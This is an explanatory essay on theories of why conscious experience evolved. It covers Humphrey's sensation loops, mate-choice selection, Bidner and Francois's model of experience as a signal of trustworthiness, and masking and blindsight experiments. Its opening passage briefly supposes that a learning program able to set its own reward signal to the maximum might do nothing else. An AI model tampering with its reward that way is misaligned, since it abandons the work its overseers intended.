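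If pleasure is a neural state, people who seek pleasure are seeking that state, even if they know nothing about opioid receptors, so experience explains their behaviour. But if pleasure merely accompanies the state, the state could still produce both the behaviour and people's belief that they act for the sake of the feeling. Pursuing a signal at the expense of fitness does not require feeling either. A learning program that could set its own reward signal to the maximum might do nothing else, much as rats will press a bar to stimulate their dopamine pathways.

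### Sensation and a life that matters

Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry hold that particular experiences are worth having. Humphrey claims more broadly that sensations give an animal a self, and that its life then matters to it in a new way. He distinguishes perception, which is about the outside world, such as a rock being hard, from sensation, which is about what is happening to oneself and how one evaluates it, such as a horrible pain in one's toe.

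In *The Privatization of Sensation* (2000), Humphrey describes how sensation might have evolved:

1. A simple animal like an amoeba responds to each stimulus with a suitable movement. It wriggles "saltily" when it meets salt and "redly" when red light falls on it.
2. The animal begins to need a record of what is happening to it. Its commands to move already contain this information, so it monitors them.
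3. The movements stop being useful, but the animal still needs the record. It goes on issuing the commands, which no longer reach its muscles and instead form a loop inside its brain.

Humphrey now adds that activity in such a loop can settle into complex patterns that keep recreating themselves, and that the animal interprets these patterns as sensations with a felt quality. Warm blood may have made this possible by speeding up nerve signals, which shortens the delay in the loop. Signals travel about 5 percent faster for each extra degree Celsius, so they travel almost three times as fast in a brain at 37°C as in one at 15°C. Humphrey therefore suspects that only mammals and birds have experience.

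This history suggests an answer to James's question about why harmful things feel bad. If pain is how an animal monitors its own command to reject something, pain should resemble rejection. In Humphrey's account, selection shaped the responses while they were visible, and the sensations kept their character after the responses became private. He compares sensations to the hands of a clock, which still turn the way shadows moved on sundials. But a machine can also monitor its own commands, and Humphrey does not explain why monitoring a command to reject something should feel unpleasant.

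In 2000, Humphrey thought sensations were useful mainly because they "flag the present", keeping an animal from confusing what is happening now with what it remembers or expects. He now puts more weight on the self. People with blindsight tend to feel that their correct guesses have nothing to do with them, and Humphrey infers that a person without any sensations would have no sense of self. In his view, having a self makes an animal value its own life and helps it understand what others feel by imagining itself in their place.

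One of Humphrey's own cases weakens this inference. A man known as TN lost the primary visual cortex on both sides of his brain after two strokes. He said he had no visual sensations, yet he was clearly aware of what he saw and commented on it without prompting. Humphrey suggests that other patients disown their blindsight because they compare it with normal vision in the rest of the visual field. If so, their sense that the guesses are not theirs may come from this contrast and not just from the lack of sensation.

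Humphrey's view also implies that frogs, lobsters and octopuses protect themselves, feed and reproduce without feeling anything. Caring about one's life must therefore add something to behaviour that already works well without feeling. His best candidate is social understanding, but that would explain experience less well in mammals that live mostly alone.

### How preferences shape other organisms

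An animal's preferences can also affect how other organisms evolve. Jablonka and Ginsburg use the term "mental selection" for selection by animals that consciously perceive and evaluate what they choose. They place it between ordinary natural selection and the artificial selection people use to breed dogs or wheat.

The Australian peacock spider is an example of how this might work. The male spreads two colourful flaps and vibrates them while he waves his third pair of legs and sways. If the female is not impressed, she may eat him. Females that compare such displays favour males that perform well, and the display becomes more elaborate over generations.

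The organism that changes does not have to be conscious. Bee orchids look and smell so much like female bees that males try to mate with them and carry away their pollen. Jablonka and Ginsburg argue that the males' ability to tell better imitations from worse ones produced this resemblance. Predators can have a similar effect. Young giant prickly stick insects resemble the ants in whose nest they hatch, and the adults look like crumpled leaves, because animals that could recognize a poor disguise removed the insects that had one.

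In *Evolutionary Implications of the Subjective Experience of Animals*, Prum argues that an animal's subjective evaluation of others is a separate criterion of success, distinct from survival and from the number of young an animal can produce. Suppose a plain male bird has a 0.8 chance of surviving to breed and attracts one mate if he does, while a showy male has a 0.4 chance but attracts three. The plain male averages 0.8 matings and the showy male 1.2, so showiness spreads even though it halves the chance of survival. This is consistent with selection for fitness, because attracting mates is part of a male's fitness and the females' preferences have changed which males are fit.

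Mate choice could work without feeling, since a female that ranked males without feeling anything would have the same effect on their descendants. Jablonka and Ginsburg reply that comparing such complex patterns requires unlimited associative learning, and therefore experience. But inborn preferences can favour extreme signals without much learning, as the oystercatcher's preference for giant eggs shows. An elaborate display is good evidence that some animal could tell it from a simpler one, but weaker evidence that the animal enjoyed it.

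### What could pay for acting against fitness

If experience lets animals pursue pleasures that lower their fitness, selection should tend to remove either the experience or the pursuit, unless something compensates for the loss. Suppose an animal without felt pleasure leaves 2 offspring on average, learning through pleasure raises this to 2.6, and chasing useless pleasures lowers it by 0.2. The animal with pleasure then leaves 2.4 offspring, more than the one without it. But a mutant that learned just as well and never chased useless pleasures would leave 2.6, and its descendants would replace both.

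Perhaps no mutant could learn from pleasure without also pursuing it, because pleasure can teach an animal to repeat an action only if the animal wants more of the pleasure. This is the most plausible reason why animals still pursue pleasures that harm them. But selection could still adjust what an animal enjoys and how soon it has had enough, so we would expect serious harm mainly from things too new for selection to have adjusted to, such as cheap sugar.

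Moncoucy and colleagues instead compare experience to a runaway process, meaning that it became a source of value in its own right, partly free of natural selection. Biologists use "runaway" for a process that the geneticist Ronald Fisher proposed for mate choice, in which a female's preference benefits her because other females share it. When most females prefer showy males, a female that chooses a showy mate tends to have showy sons, who can expect 1.2 matings in the earlier example instead of 0.8. The pursuit of pleasure usually lacks this feedback. An animal that loves sugar, for example, gains nothing from other animals loving it too.

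Mate choice could therefore make a preference stable even if it began as a mere liking. The preference remains stable only while showy males do better overall. If the displays grow until the added danger cancels out the benefit of extra matings, a choosy female gains nothing from her sons' looks, and any time she spends choosing puts her at a disadvantage. The display may also indicate that a male is healthy, in which case her choice helps her offspring more directly. Jablonka and Ginsburg do not favor either explanation.

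Experience could have a more general benefit in motivating exploration. Jablonka and Ginsburg suggest that animals enjoy exploring because it gives them knowledge they can use later. A mouse that investigates every hole while it is safe will know where to hide when an owl appears. It doesn't need to foresee the owl, so enjoying exploration for its own sake serves it better than exploring only when it has a reason to. The same enjoyment can lead to addiction when it gets out of control. This account is good evidence that selection could favour an intrinsic motive to explore, although a program can also explore without an immediate reward and presumably doesn't enjoy it.

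Moncoucy and colleagues mention that music may strengthen social bonds and that taking risks may impress potential mates. They think these benefits may be exaptations, which arose after people already valued the activities. They also say that only research can settle this, which matters because it is easy to invent a benefit for almost any pastime.

Unpleasant feelings can also be useful even when they seem wasteful. An animal that recognizes danger from partial clues will often be frightened by something harmless. If fleeing reduces its fitness by 1 unit and failing to flee from a predator reduces it by 100, it should flee whenever the chance of a predator is above 1 percent. Just above that threshold, about 99 of every 100 escapes would be unnecessary, but the animal would still be better off than one that waited to be sure.

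Jablonka and Ginsburg think that the first conscious animals suffered more than was useful because they learned to fear too many things. They propose that the ability to forget evolved partly to limit this. Birch and colleagues predict that the genes involved in active forgetting changed together with those involved in this kind of learning. If confirmed, this would be evidence that learning had drawbacks and that selection compensated for them. It could not show that the drawback was suffering, because an animal that learned to avoid too many harmless things would waste time and energy whether or not it felt afraid.

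## Private experience as a signal of trustworthiness

Theories in which experience helps an animal plan, learn or choose all face the objection that the animal could do these things just as well without feeling anything. The economists Bidner and Francois (2025), in *Why Are We Conscious?*, accept this objection. In their model, a pang of guilt has no effect on what a person does at the time, but it is useful later, when the person describes it to others who are deciding whom to trust.

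### Why trustworthiness is hard to signal

Suppose two hunters go after a dangerous animal together. The hunt goes better if both take risks, but each hunter is better off leaving the risks to the other. Economists call this kind of situation a prisoner's dilemma. These invented payoffs, in units of fitness, describe one:

| | With a cooperative partner | With a non-cooperative partner |
|---|---|---|
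| A cooperator gets | 3 | 0 |
| A non-cooperator gets | 6 | 1 |

A non-cooperator does better than a cooperator whether or not its partner cooperates. If people pair up at random, cooperators die out and everyone gets a payoff of 1, although two cooperators would have got 3 each. Animals can avoid this by cooperating only with relatives, as ants do, or by dealing with the same partners repeatedly and punishing cheats. Neither solution explains why people tip waiters they will never see again.

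Cooperators could also survive if they recognized one another. The biologist Richard Dawkins imagined a mutation that gives cooperators green beards. *The Evolution of Consciousness*, an informal essay by Bidner and Francois, explains that this would not last, because a second mutation could produce non-cooperators with green beards, who would exploit the cooperators and do best. A useful sign therefore has to be harder for non-cooperators to produce than for cooperators.

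The essay's example of such a sign is the peacock's tail, which only a strong bird can carry. The biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed in 1975 that such signals are honest because they handicap the signaller. Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, argue that this idea is wrong. Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, prove that an honest signal can leave the honest signaller unharmed, or even benefit it, as long as a dishonest signaller would lose more by sending the signal than it would gain.

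Számadó, Samu and Takács (2022), in *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, tested this with 196 students. A computer secretly assigned each sender high or low quality, and the sender chose one of two signals. Receivers decided whether to give the sender a resource, and succeeded by giving it to high-quality senders and refusing low-quality ones. When both signals had the same price, 49 percent of signals were honest. When the stronger signal cost every sender 1,500 Hungarian forints more than the weaker one, 56 percent were honest. When it cost low-quality senders 1,500 forints more but high-quality senders only 200 more, 71 percent were honest. Honesty did not differ significantly between conditions where high-quality senders paid for the strong signal, sent it for free or earned money by sending it.

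Bidner and Francois's model works the same way despite the comparison with the peacock, because the signal is a burden only for people who lie about their inner lives.

### Experience as a set of labels

Each person in the model has an "economic type", either cooperator or non-cooperator, and a consciousness level, q, which is the number of different experiences the person can have. When something happens to the person, their brain enters a state that produces a response. The brain also attaches one of q labels to this state, or no label. These labels are the person's experiences. Someone at level 0 feels nothing, and someone at level 1 has a single experience that accompanies only some brain states.

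The brain state causes both the response and the label, so the feeling accompanies the behaviour without causing it. This is close to Huxley's view, except that the labels give people information about what it is like to be them, which they use later when they talk.

Cooperators and non-cooperators respond differently to some situations, so Bidner and Francois assume that the two groups also have different experiences. A cooperator who cheats in an exam might feel guilty, think about confessing and sleep badly, while a non-cooperator might feel little. As partial support, they cite evidence that people with different personalities report different feelings about the same events.

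People in the model choose partners by comparing reports of their inner lives. A cooperator only has to describe what happened inside. A non-cooperator who wants to pass as a cooperator has to work out what a cooperator would have felt, which is harder when cooperators have richer inner lives. This is the cost of mimicry, M. Both types also pay a biological cost, B, for a brain that can produce the experiences. Suppose the two costs are:

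M(q) = 2 + 0.2(q − 1)

B(q) = 0.2 + 0.05(q − 1)²

The essay supports its claim that experience takes energy with estimates of how much glucose and oxygen the brain uses when people are conscious and unconscious, but these estimates also reflect differences in processing.

### How the level of consciousness rises

At level 1, mimicry costs 2. Let p be the share of cooperators at this level, and suppose that every non-cooperator pretends to be one. Everyone then gives the same reports and has the same chance, p, of getting a cooperative partner. Before the biological cost, the average payoffs are:

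Cooperator: 3p

Non-cooperator: 6p + (1 − p) − M = 1 + 5p − M

The two payoffs are equal when p = (M − 1)/2, which is 0.5 at level 1. If the share of cooperators rose to 0.6, non-cooperators would get 2 and cooperators only 1.8, so the share would fall again. If it dropped to 0.4, cooperators would get 1.2 and non-cooperators 1, so the share would rise again. At a share of 0.5, non-cooperators also do better by pretending, because a pretender gets 1.5, while one who told the truth would end up with another non-cooperator and get 1.

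The balance depends on a property of the payoffs that Bidner and Francois call "decreasing differences". A cooperative partner raises a non-cooperator's payoff by 5, from 1 to 6, but raises a cooperator's by only 3. Non-cooperators therefore benefit more when cooperators become common, which stops cooperators from taking over. If a cooperative partner raised cooperators' payoffs by at least as much as non-cooperators', whichever type was ahead would stay ahead until the other died out.

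Consciousness can rise above a given level only if both cooperators and non-cooperators survive at that level. A richer inner life uses more biological resources, which are wasted if only non-cooperators remain, because there are no cooperative partners to find. The extra resources also bring no benefit if only cooperators remain, because everyone already has a cooperative partner.

While both types survive, a higher level makes pretending harder, which increases the share of cooperators and everyone's chance of a good partner. The last column of this table subtracts the biological cost and the payoff of 1 that people would get in an unconscious population:

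| Level q | Cost of mimicry | Share of cooperators | Average payoff | Biological cost | Net advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 50% | 1.5 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 60% | 1.8 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 70% | 2.1 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 2.6 | 80% | 2.4 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 90% | 2.7 | 1.00 | 0.70 |

Evolution stops at level 4, because the fifth experience uses more resources than it gains. The paper's general formula gives the same numbers. As long as both types survive, the net advantage is:

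A(q) = δ₁/(δ₀ − δ₁) × [M(q) − L] − B(q)

Here δ₁ = 3 is the value of a cooperative partner to a cooperator, and δ₀ = 5 is the value of that partner to a non-cooperator. Cooperators die out if the cost of mimicry is below L, which is the extra payoff from not cooperating with a non-cooperative partner (1) multiplied by δ₀/δ₁, or about 1.67. At level 4, the advantage is 1.5 × (2.6 − 1.67) − 0.65, or 0.75.

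### When consciousness fails to evolve

The cost of mimicking someone at level 1 has to lie between two bounds, 1.8 and 3 in this example. If it were 1.7, cooperators would survive but make up only 35 percent of the population. The average payoff would be 1.05, or 0.85 after the biological cost, which is less than the 1 that unconscious people would get. If it were 3 or more, non-cooperators would die out at level 1, and the level would stop there.

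The same upper bound limits how rich experience can become. In the example, the penalty for mimicry is 3 at level 6, so the level could never rise above 6 even if experience used almost no resources. If each new experience added 0.5 to the penalty instead of 0.2, the level would stop rising at 3. Experiences that are better at exposing liars therefore lead to a simpler inner life, because the liars disappear sooner.

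Bidner and Francois also assume that consciousness evolves one level at a time and stops rising once the next level would be a disadvantage. Suppose the biological cost were 0.4 higher at every level above 0. Level 4 would still have an advantage of 0.35, but level 1 would have a disadvantage of 0.1. People at level 1 would die out before any of their descendants could reach level 2, and the population would remain unconscious.

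This first step is a problem for the theory. Richness is supposed to make an inner life hard to fake, but at level 1 there is only one experience to report. According to the essay, if cooperators could report only that they felt bad, non-cooperators could easily copy them. Yet in the example, the first experience has to make mimicry cost more than 1.8, while each later one adds only 0.2. Bidner and Francois could answer that even a single feeling might accompany some situations and not others in a complicated pattern. With 30 situations there are more than a billion possible patterns, and a liar would have to learn the right one.

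The model can produce any level of consciousness if one chooses suitable costs. So the mechanism could lead to an inner life as rich as ours, but the model does not predict that it would, because nobody has measured the costs. The paper cites evidence that people who misreport their emotions become more tense and feel worse. This evidence shows that lying about feelings is unpleasant, but not that it gets harder as inner lives get richer.

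The mathematics also differs from the essay's description of cooperators finding each other through conversation. At level 4, all the non-cooperators pretend, so everyone gives the same reports and pairs up at random. Cooperators benefit only because the effort of pretending keeps non-cooperators down to 20 percent of the population.

For this to work, a non-cooperator who tells the truth must do badly. The paper's proofs assume that a truthful non-cooperator always gets a non-cooperative partner. But in its description of the model, someone whose report nobody shares gets a random partner. Taken literally, this would give a lone honest non-cooperator an 80 percent chance of a cooperative partner without the burden of pretending, so the other non-cooperators would stop pretending too. The proofs' assumption is reasonable if there are always a few honest non-cooperators to pair up with each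 other.

### Why experience is private

One person cannot directly observe what another feels. Frith and Metzinger (2016) describe the problem this creates for science, which must study objectively something that seems available only to the person who has it. Bidner and Francois argue that experience must be private if it evolved to help cooperators find partners. If people could see each other's experiences, they would know who the cooperators were without needing reports. Nobody could pretend, and a brain that used resources to produce experiences would gain nothing from them.

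The last step does not follow. If people recognized cooperators by their visible guilt, the guilt would be useful, since a cooperator who lost it would also lose partners. Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, makes a similar point about blushing. A blush may reveal a lie, but being known as someone who blushes can be a great advantage where people need to trust each other.

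Bidner and Francois could reply that a blush is a kind of green beard, because a mutation might produce cheats who blush like honest people. But private feelings have the same weakness. Someone who felt the same guilt as a cooperator and cheated anyway could describe that guilt truthfully, without the effort of pretending. The model excludes such people by assuming that cooperators and cheats have different experiences.

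Another, simpler explanation for privacy is that the skull hides brain activity from other people. The activity that controls breathing is just as hidden, whether or not the person feels it.

The paper finds three other features of experience that fit the theory, although the model does not strictly require them:

- People seem to be aware of only one thing at a time. Since we can talk about only one thing at a time, several streams of experience would add little to our reports. But an animal also has only one body and cannot feed and flee at once, which could explain the same limit without any reports.
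- Nobody can fully describe what red looks like. Listeners do not need a full description, as long as they can tell which situations produce the same experience.
- We can imagine how we would feel in situations we have never been in. This lets people compare their reactions to many more situations than they could live through.

Most experiences don't reveal whether someone is trustworthy, since cooperators and non-cooperators presumably see the same sunset and taste the same bread. Bidner and Francois answer that people need common ground before they can compare their reactions. Two people cannot discuss how it feels to cheat a partner unless they agree about what happened. This explains why both need similar information about the world, but a brain could use that information to describe an event without experiencing colours or tastes.

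### Species that cooperate only with relatives

In the model, a conscious population always contains some cooperators, so Bidner and Francois conclude that a species whose members never cooperate with non-relatives is not conscious. This rules out amoebae and probably insects, which the essay says cooperate only with relatives. Cooperation between non-relatives does not prove that a species is conscious, because animals can also cooperate when they meet repeatedly and punish cheats. The essay suggests that humans may be the only conscious species.

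Van Hateren also doubts that social insects have experience, but traces experience to communication between close partners, such as a mother and her infant, who would not need Bidner and Francois's signal. Bidner and Francois's theory implies that many animals lack experience, although most researchers believe those animals have it. Good evidence of pain in a species that lives alone would count heavily against the theory.

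The need for reports excludes even more animals. A wolf may cooperate with unrelated wolves, but it cannot tell them how it felt when it hung back during a hunt. *Why Are No Animal Communication Systems Simple Languages?* (Penn and Számadó, 2021) describes humans as the only species to have evolved language. Bidner and Francois agree that consciousness seems to require fairly sophisticated messages, though they think simpler messages might be enough for animals with few experiences.

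Animals can signal honestly without words. *Real‐time social selection maintains honesty of a dynamic visual signal* reports an experiment in which researchers altered the facial stripes of cooperative fish. Other fish apparently punish a false signal within moments. Fish with darkened stripes received 2.6 times more aggression than unaltered fish, and fish with paled stripes received 1.5 times more.

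However, a stripe does not report an inner life, and punishment can keep signals honest even if the signaller has no inner life. *Social structure, opportunistic punishment and the evolution of honest signaling* describes a model in which agents do not remember past behaviour and have no interest in being truthful, but punish anyone who deceives them. Signals become reliable if the punishment is harsh enough. Allowing simpler messages would therefore extend Bidner and Francois's theory to more species, but would also weaken the reason to think those species need experience.

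### Whether the labels have to be felt

The mathematics represents an experience as a number from 1 to q, so the number could equally stand for a code that a person's brain attaches to certain states without the person feeling anything. If only that person could access the codes, and if cooperators and non-cooperators had different ones, the codes would be as private and as hard to imitate as feelings. Cooperators could report them, while non-cooperators would have to learn them, and every result in the table would be the same.

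In the paper's example, cooperators see red when someone cheats them and also when they watch someone cheat another person, while non-cooperators see red only in the first case. Bidner and Francois point out that listeners only need to know that the speaker has the same experience in both cases, not what red looks like to the speaker. By the same reasoning, the signal would work even if red did not look like anything to the speaker.

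Bidner and Francois object to other theories on the grounds that neural activity could cause a useful action without any feeling. The same objection applies to their own theory, because a report is also an action. The brain state behind a cooperator's guilt could cause the cooperator to say "I felt awful" without feeling any guilt.

The model's comparison with people who feel nothing is the wrong one. At level 4, a cooperator gets 2.4 and loses 0.65 to the biological demands of consciousness. An unconscious cooperator who learned to give the same reports and lost less than 0.65 in doing so would do better and replace the conscious ones. Bidner and Francois exclude this by assuming that faking a higher level of consciousness uses at least as many resources as having it. That is plausible for someone who has to learn every report from other people, but a cooperator with unfelt codes would get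 the reports from the codes. If the codes used fewer resources than feelings, selection would favour the codes.

Bidner and Francois concede part of this. They say that their theory largely does not address how a physical state produces a feeling, and that they have not proven that social dilemmas require consciousness. They claim only to have given conditions for the evolution of something that "bears many resemblances to consciousness".

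Their best defence is that these resemblances are enough. People with such labels would have inner states that nobody else could observe, that differed from person to person and that were hard to put fully into words. They would talk about these states constantly and judge one another by them. If experience is a neural state, the labels are a good candidate for it, and they could not exist without the feeling. The theory would then explain why people have an elaborate inner life that they love to discuss but that seems to contribute little to what they are doing at the time.

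This defence implies that a computer simulation of the model would have private experiences, since it would also have private labels and report them. Many people would reject that, though Bidner and Francois accept that evolving computer programs could become conscious under the right conditions. Someone who finds this implausible could say that the theory explains only why people describe themselves as having private experiences. Mazor offers a similarly limited explanation in *Mind-body dualism as social signalling*, which uses social signalling and self-deception to explain why people have the intuition that their experience is immaterial, rather than why they have experience.

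Bidner and Francois could also borrow the comparison with DNA. If our ancestors already had feelings such as pain and fear, it may have been easier for evolution to add to them than to build a separate set of unfelt codes. Guilt and shame could then have evolved because they helped people show they were trustworthy. This version is more plausible than the original theory and fits much better with experience in other animals. But it would explain only why human experience became so rich. Bidner and Francois would also have to give up the claim that species without cooperation beyond kin feel nothing.

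## Tests in human and animal brains

If an animal needs subjective experience to evaluate its actions, it should evaluate them badly when something removes that experience. If it evaluates them just as well, experience probably has another role, or none. This test applies to theories in which feeling helps an animal learn, plan or choose, but not to Bidner and Francois's theory, in which a feeling has no effect on the action it accompanies.

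Researchers cannot remove an experience without also changing the stimulus or the brain, so if evaluation is then impaired, that other change might be the cause. Intact evaluation is easier to interpret because it suggests that evaluation doesn't require the experience, as long as the experience is really gone. The result also depends on which experience the researchers remove. For example, someone who cannot see a cue can still enjoy the reward that follows it.

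### Learning from cues people cannot see

Researchers usually hide a cue by masking it. A symbol appears for a fraction of a second between two scrambled images, and people see only the scrambled images.

*Subliminal Instrumental Conditioning Demonstrated in the Human Brain* (Pessiglione, Petrovic and colleagues, 2008) used masking to test whether 20 people could learn the value of symbols they did not see. On each trial, they chose between a risky response and a safe one. Depending on the hidden symbol, the risky response won £1, lost £1 or changed nothing. By the end, people chose correctly 63 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50 percent, and they won £7.50 on average. When they later saw the symbols unmasked, they preferred the ones that had won them money, though they recognized none of them. Activity in the ventral striatum followed the values and prediction errors that a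 simple learning program calculated from the same trials.

To check that the masks worked, the team flashed pairs of masked symbols and asked people whether the two differed. They were right 48 percent of the time. Mastropasqua and Turatto (2015), in *Attention is necessary for subliminal instrumental conditioning*, also reported learning from unseen cues, but only when people were attending to the place where the cue appeared.

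Later experiments mostly failed to find such learning. Reber, Samimizad and Mormann (2018), in *Cue discriminability predicts instrumental conditioning*, tested 29 people with pictures of objects, adding visual noise to suit each person's eyesight. They raised the stakes from €0.20 to €1 as the pictures became harder to see, to keep people interested. They found no evidence of learning after excluding the contribution of conscious sight.

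Skora, Yeomans and colleagues (2021) reported two experiments in *Evidence that instrumental conditioning requires conscious awareness in humans*. One used a more sensitive version of the original task. The other hid the cue by showing a flashing pattern to one eye, shortened the delay before the reward, and replaced money with a reward that is pleasant in itself. People learned nothing in either experiment. In *Feasibility of unconscious instrumental conditioning* (Skora, Livermore and colleagues, 2020), two of the same researchers and three others published their plan to repeat the original experiment before running it. FORRT's *Subliminal Instrumental Conditioning Demonstrated in the Human Brain*, an entry in a database of replications, lists the replication as failed.

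These studies often measure learning with a score called d′:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of rewarding cues a person approaches, F is the share of punishing cues they approach, and z converts each share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. Someone who cannot tell the cues apart scores 0. Someone who approaches 63 percent of the rewarding cues and 37 percent of the punishing ones scores 0.33 − (−0.33) = 0.66, which is close to the original result.

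Two other experiments give scores that can be compared with it. In *Awareness is required for autonomic performance monitoring in instrumental learning* (Skora, Livermore and colleagues, 2022), people tried to learn from masked symbols while the researchers recorded their heartbeats. In *Stimulus awareness is necessary for both instrumental learning and instrumental responding* (Skora, Scott and Jocham, 2024), people learned about some symbols in plain view and others masked, and were then tested on both sets masked. After every trial, both teams asked participants whether the symbol was symmetrical and whether they were guessing. They excluded trials on which the participant was correct and reported any confidence.

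| Experiment | People analysed | d′ | Equivalent share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessiglione and colleagues, masked learning | 20 | about 0.7 | 63% |
| Skora and colleagues, 2022, masked learning | 27 | 0.07 | 51% |
| Skora and colleagues, 2024, masked learning | 25 | 0.03 | 51% |
| Skora and colleagues, 2024, visible learning | 25 | 2.90 | 93% |
| Skora and colleagues, 2024, masked test after visible learning | 23 | −0.26 | 45% |

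The last column assumes that people make both kinds of mistake equally often. The 2022 data were almost four times as likely if people had learned nothing as if they had learned about as much as in the original experiment. The 2024 data are also evidence against learning, unless the expected effect is smaller than a d′ of about 0.3, or 56 percent correct. An effect as large as the original is therefore unlikely, but the experiments could have missed a much smaller one.

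The timing of heartbeats seemed to support this conclusion. When people saw the symbol, the gap between heartbeats was about 23 milliseconds longer after a loss than after a win, compared with a difference of only about 1 millisecond when they did not see it. Skora and colleagues infer that the brain had not learned what to expect from the unseen symbols. However, people showed no clear learning when they saw the symbols either, possibly because there were too few of those trials, so it is unclear what the heartbeat difference reflects.

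### Weak signals and faint experiences

The last row of the table shows the most surprising result. People had learned the values of the visible symbols almost perfectly, but they could not use this knowledge when the same symbols were masked. Skora and colleagues conclude that choosing actions for their outcomes depends on consciousness, even after learning is complete.

Another experiment suggests a less interesting explanation. Höhmann, Jocham and Skora (2025), in *Habitual control of instrumental behaviour requires conscious stimulus perception*, trained people to take or refuse ice creams in response to symbols. After 400 trials, the researchers changed which ice creams were worth taking. People's old habits interfered with their choices when they could see the symbols. When the symbols were masked, the 75 people in the analysis performed at chance and showed no sign of either the habits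 or the new goals.

Habits are among the behaviours researchers most often assume to be unconscious, so if a masked symbol cannot trigger even a habit, the mask may have removed much of the information about the symbol along with the experience of it. Reber and colleagues explain that this is hard to avoid because the stimulus has to be too weak for people to identify but strong enough to affect what they do. On an ordinary screen, people may see most images shown for 50 milliseconds, while images shown for 33 milliseconds, the next shorter time the screen allows, may be too weak to have any effect.

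Skora's teams reduced this problem by using faint symbols that could stay on the screen longer, often for more than 200 milliseconds. People have learned simple links between sights and sounds with similar masks, so the masks apparently don't block all the information. But guiding a choice may take more information than linking a sight with a sound.

Reports can also miss experiences that people did have. *Unconscious learning of likes and dislikes is persistent, resilient, and reconsolidates* distinguishes between asking people what they experienced and testing whether they can tell stimuli apart. Someone who glimpses a corner of a symbol may use that glimpse to choose but call the answer a guess. Pessiglione and colleagues excluded two people who could describe parts of the symbols and had won unusually large amounts. Other participants may have had fainter glimpses that the final test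 did not detect.

A weak stimulus therefore makes unconscious processing look less capable than it is, while an experience that the test fails to detect makes it look more capable. The later experiments probably missed fewer experiences than the original one, but they did not solve the problem of weak stimuli. Researchers also disagree about what masking removes. Feldman thinks that input people are not aware of can still evoke subjective emotion, so a masked symbol might still cause some experience.

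The failures are compatible with Ginsburg and Jablonka's view that unlimited associative learning requires experience. According to *In Search of the Origins of Consciousness*, no experiment has convincingly shown this kind of learning with unseen stimuli. The closest experiments used new stimuli with several features, but did not show that people could build further links on what they had learned. However, the masked tasks required much simpler learning, which can happen without experience under Ginsburg and Jablonka's theory, so the failures do not specifically support it.

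The experiments also provide little evidence about felt value, because people saw the coin or token they had won and could enjoy winning it. The results leave open Moncoucy and colleagues' conjecture that an animal has to feel a reward to make full use of it, and Cabanac's claim that animals choose by comparing pleasures.

### Bright cues in the blind field

In blindsight, the cue can be bright and stay on for as long as the experimenter likes. Masaki Takakuwa and colleagues (2017) studied monkeys that had lost the primary visual cortex on one side of the brain. After training, a cue in the affected half of the visual field made the monkeys lick in anticipation of juice, and their dopamine neurons responded according to the expected reward. Temporarily silencing the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that receives signals from the eyes, suppressed both the licking and the dopamine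 responses.

Alfons Hamm and colleagues (2003) reported a similar result with fear. They paired a visual cue with electric shocks in a man blinded by damage to his visual cortex. He then startled more strongly when the cue was present, although he said he could not see it.

These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that an animal must consciously see a cue to learn its value. But licking and startling are automatic responses to an expected event, whereas the people in the masking experiments had to choose between actions. An animal may be able to learn that a cue predicts juice without consciously seeing it, but not to use the cue to decide what to do. That would fit Jablonka and Ginsburg's prediction that people with blindsight are capable of simple learning but not the more demanding kinds. Researchers could test this by making the reward depend on a combination of shapes in the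 blind area.

The philosopher Ian Phillips (2021) doubts that blindsight is unconscious. He argues that patients have very poor conscious vision and are reluctant to call it seeing. The objection is stronger for monkeys, because nobody can ask them what they see. So although blindsight studies avoid the problem of weak stimuli, they may still miss conscious experiences that subjects don't report.

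### Learning across a gap

Trace conditioning tests whether people have to know that one event predicts another. A tone comes before a puff of air to the eye, and people gradually learn to blink in time. In delay conditioning, a simpler procedure, the tone continues until the puff. In trace conditioning, a silent gap separates the two, so the brain has to retain something about the tone after it ends.

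Robert Clark and Larry Squire (1998) found that when a gap of half a second to a second separated a tone from a puff of air to the eye, volunteers learned to link the two only if they had noticed that the tone predicted the puff. Noticing made no difference when there was no gap. People with amnesia from damage to the hippocampus also learned normally without a gap but failed to learn with one. These results suggested that simple conditioning is automatic, while linking events across time requires awareness.

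A larger experiment makes this division less convincing. In *The role of contingency awareness in single-cue human eyeblink conditioning*, researchers tested 166 people and made the link between cue and puff harder to notice. Those who noticed it were much more likely to blink in anticipation, with or without a gap between the two. This may mean that even simple conditioning depends on awareness, but people might also notice the link because they find themselves blinking before each puff.

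Tristan Bekinschtein and colleagues (2009) tried the procedure on patients in a vegetative or minimally conscious state, who could not report any awareness. Some of them learned to expect the puff across a gap, while healthy volunteers under general anaesthesia did not. Either some of these patients had experiences that doctors could not detect, or trace conditioning does not require awareness, and the experiment cannot show which.

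Linking events across time is one of the five abilities on Ginsburg and Jablonka's list, so its connection with awareness gives their theory some support. But awareness here means knowing a rule. The volunteers who failed to learn felt the puff as much as everyone else did, so their failure does not show what feeling contributes.

### Unseen faces and unfelt rewards

Masked stimuli seem more effective at changing how strongly people do something than at changing what they do. Piotr Winkielman, Kent Berridge and Julia Wilbarger (2005) showed people happy or angry faces too briefly for them to notice, then offered them a fruit-flavoured drink. Thirsty people poured and drank more after happy faces than after angry ones. In a second experiment, thirsty people were also willing to pay more for the drink after happy faces. People's ratings of their own mood did not change in either experiment.

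The authors conclude that the faces caused an emotional reaction that participants did not feel. This would be evidence that value can change behaviour without being felt. However, a change in mood could have been too slight for participants to report, or have disappeared before they rated it. Participants also tasted the drink consciously, and the faces might have made it taste better. The effect fits Brown and Birch's suggestion that unfelt states can compete for control of behaviour, but it does not show that a whole choice can be made without feeling.

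*What Is It Like to Be a Bass?*, an article about pain in fish, describes similar effects with rewards. People squeezed a handle harder for a large sum of money than for a small one, even though the picture of the money appeared too briefly for them to see. In another experiment, people who had been addicted to opioids pressed a lever for small doses of morphine that they said they could not feel.

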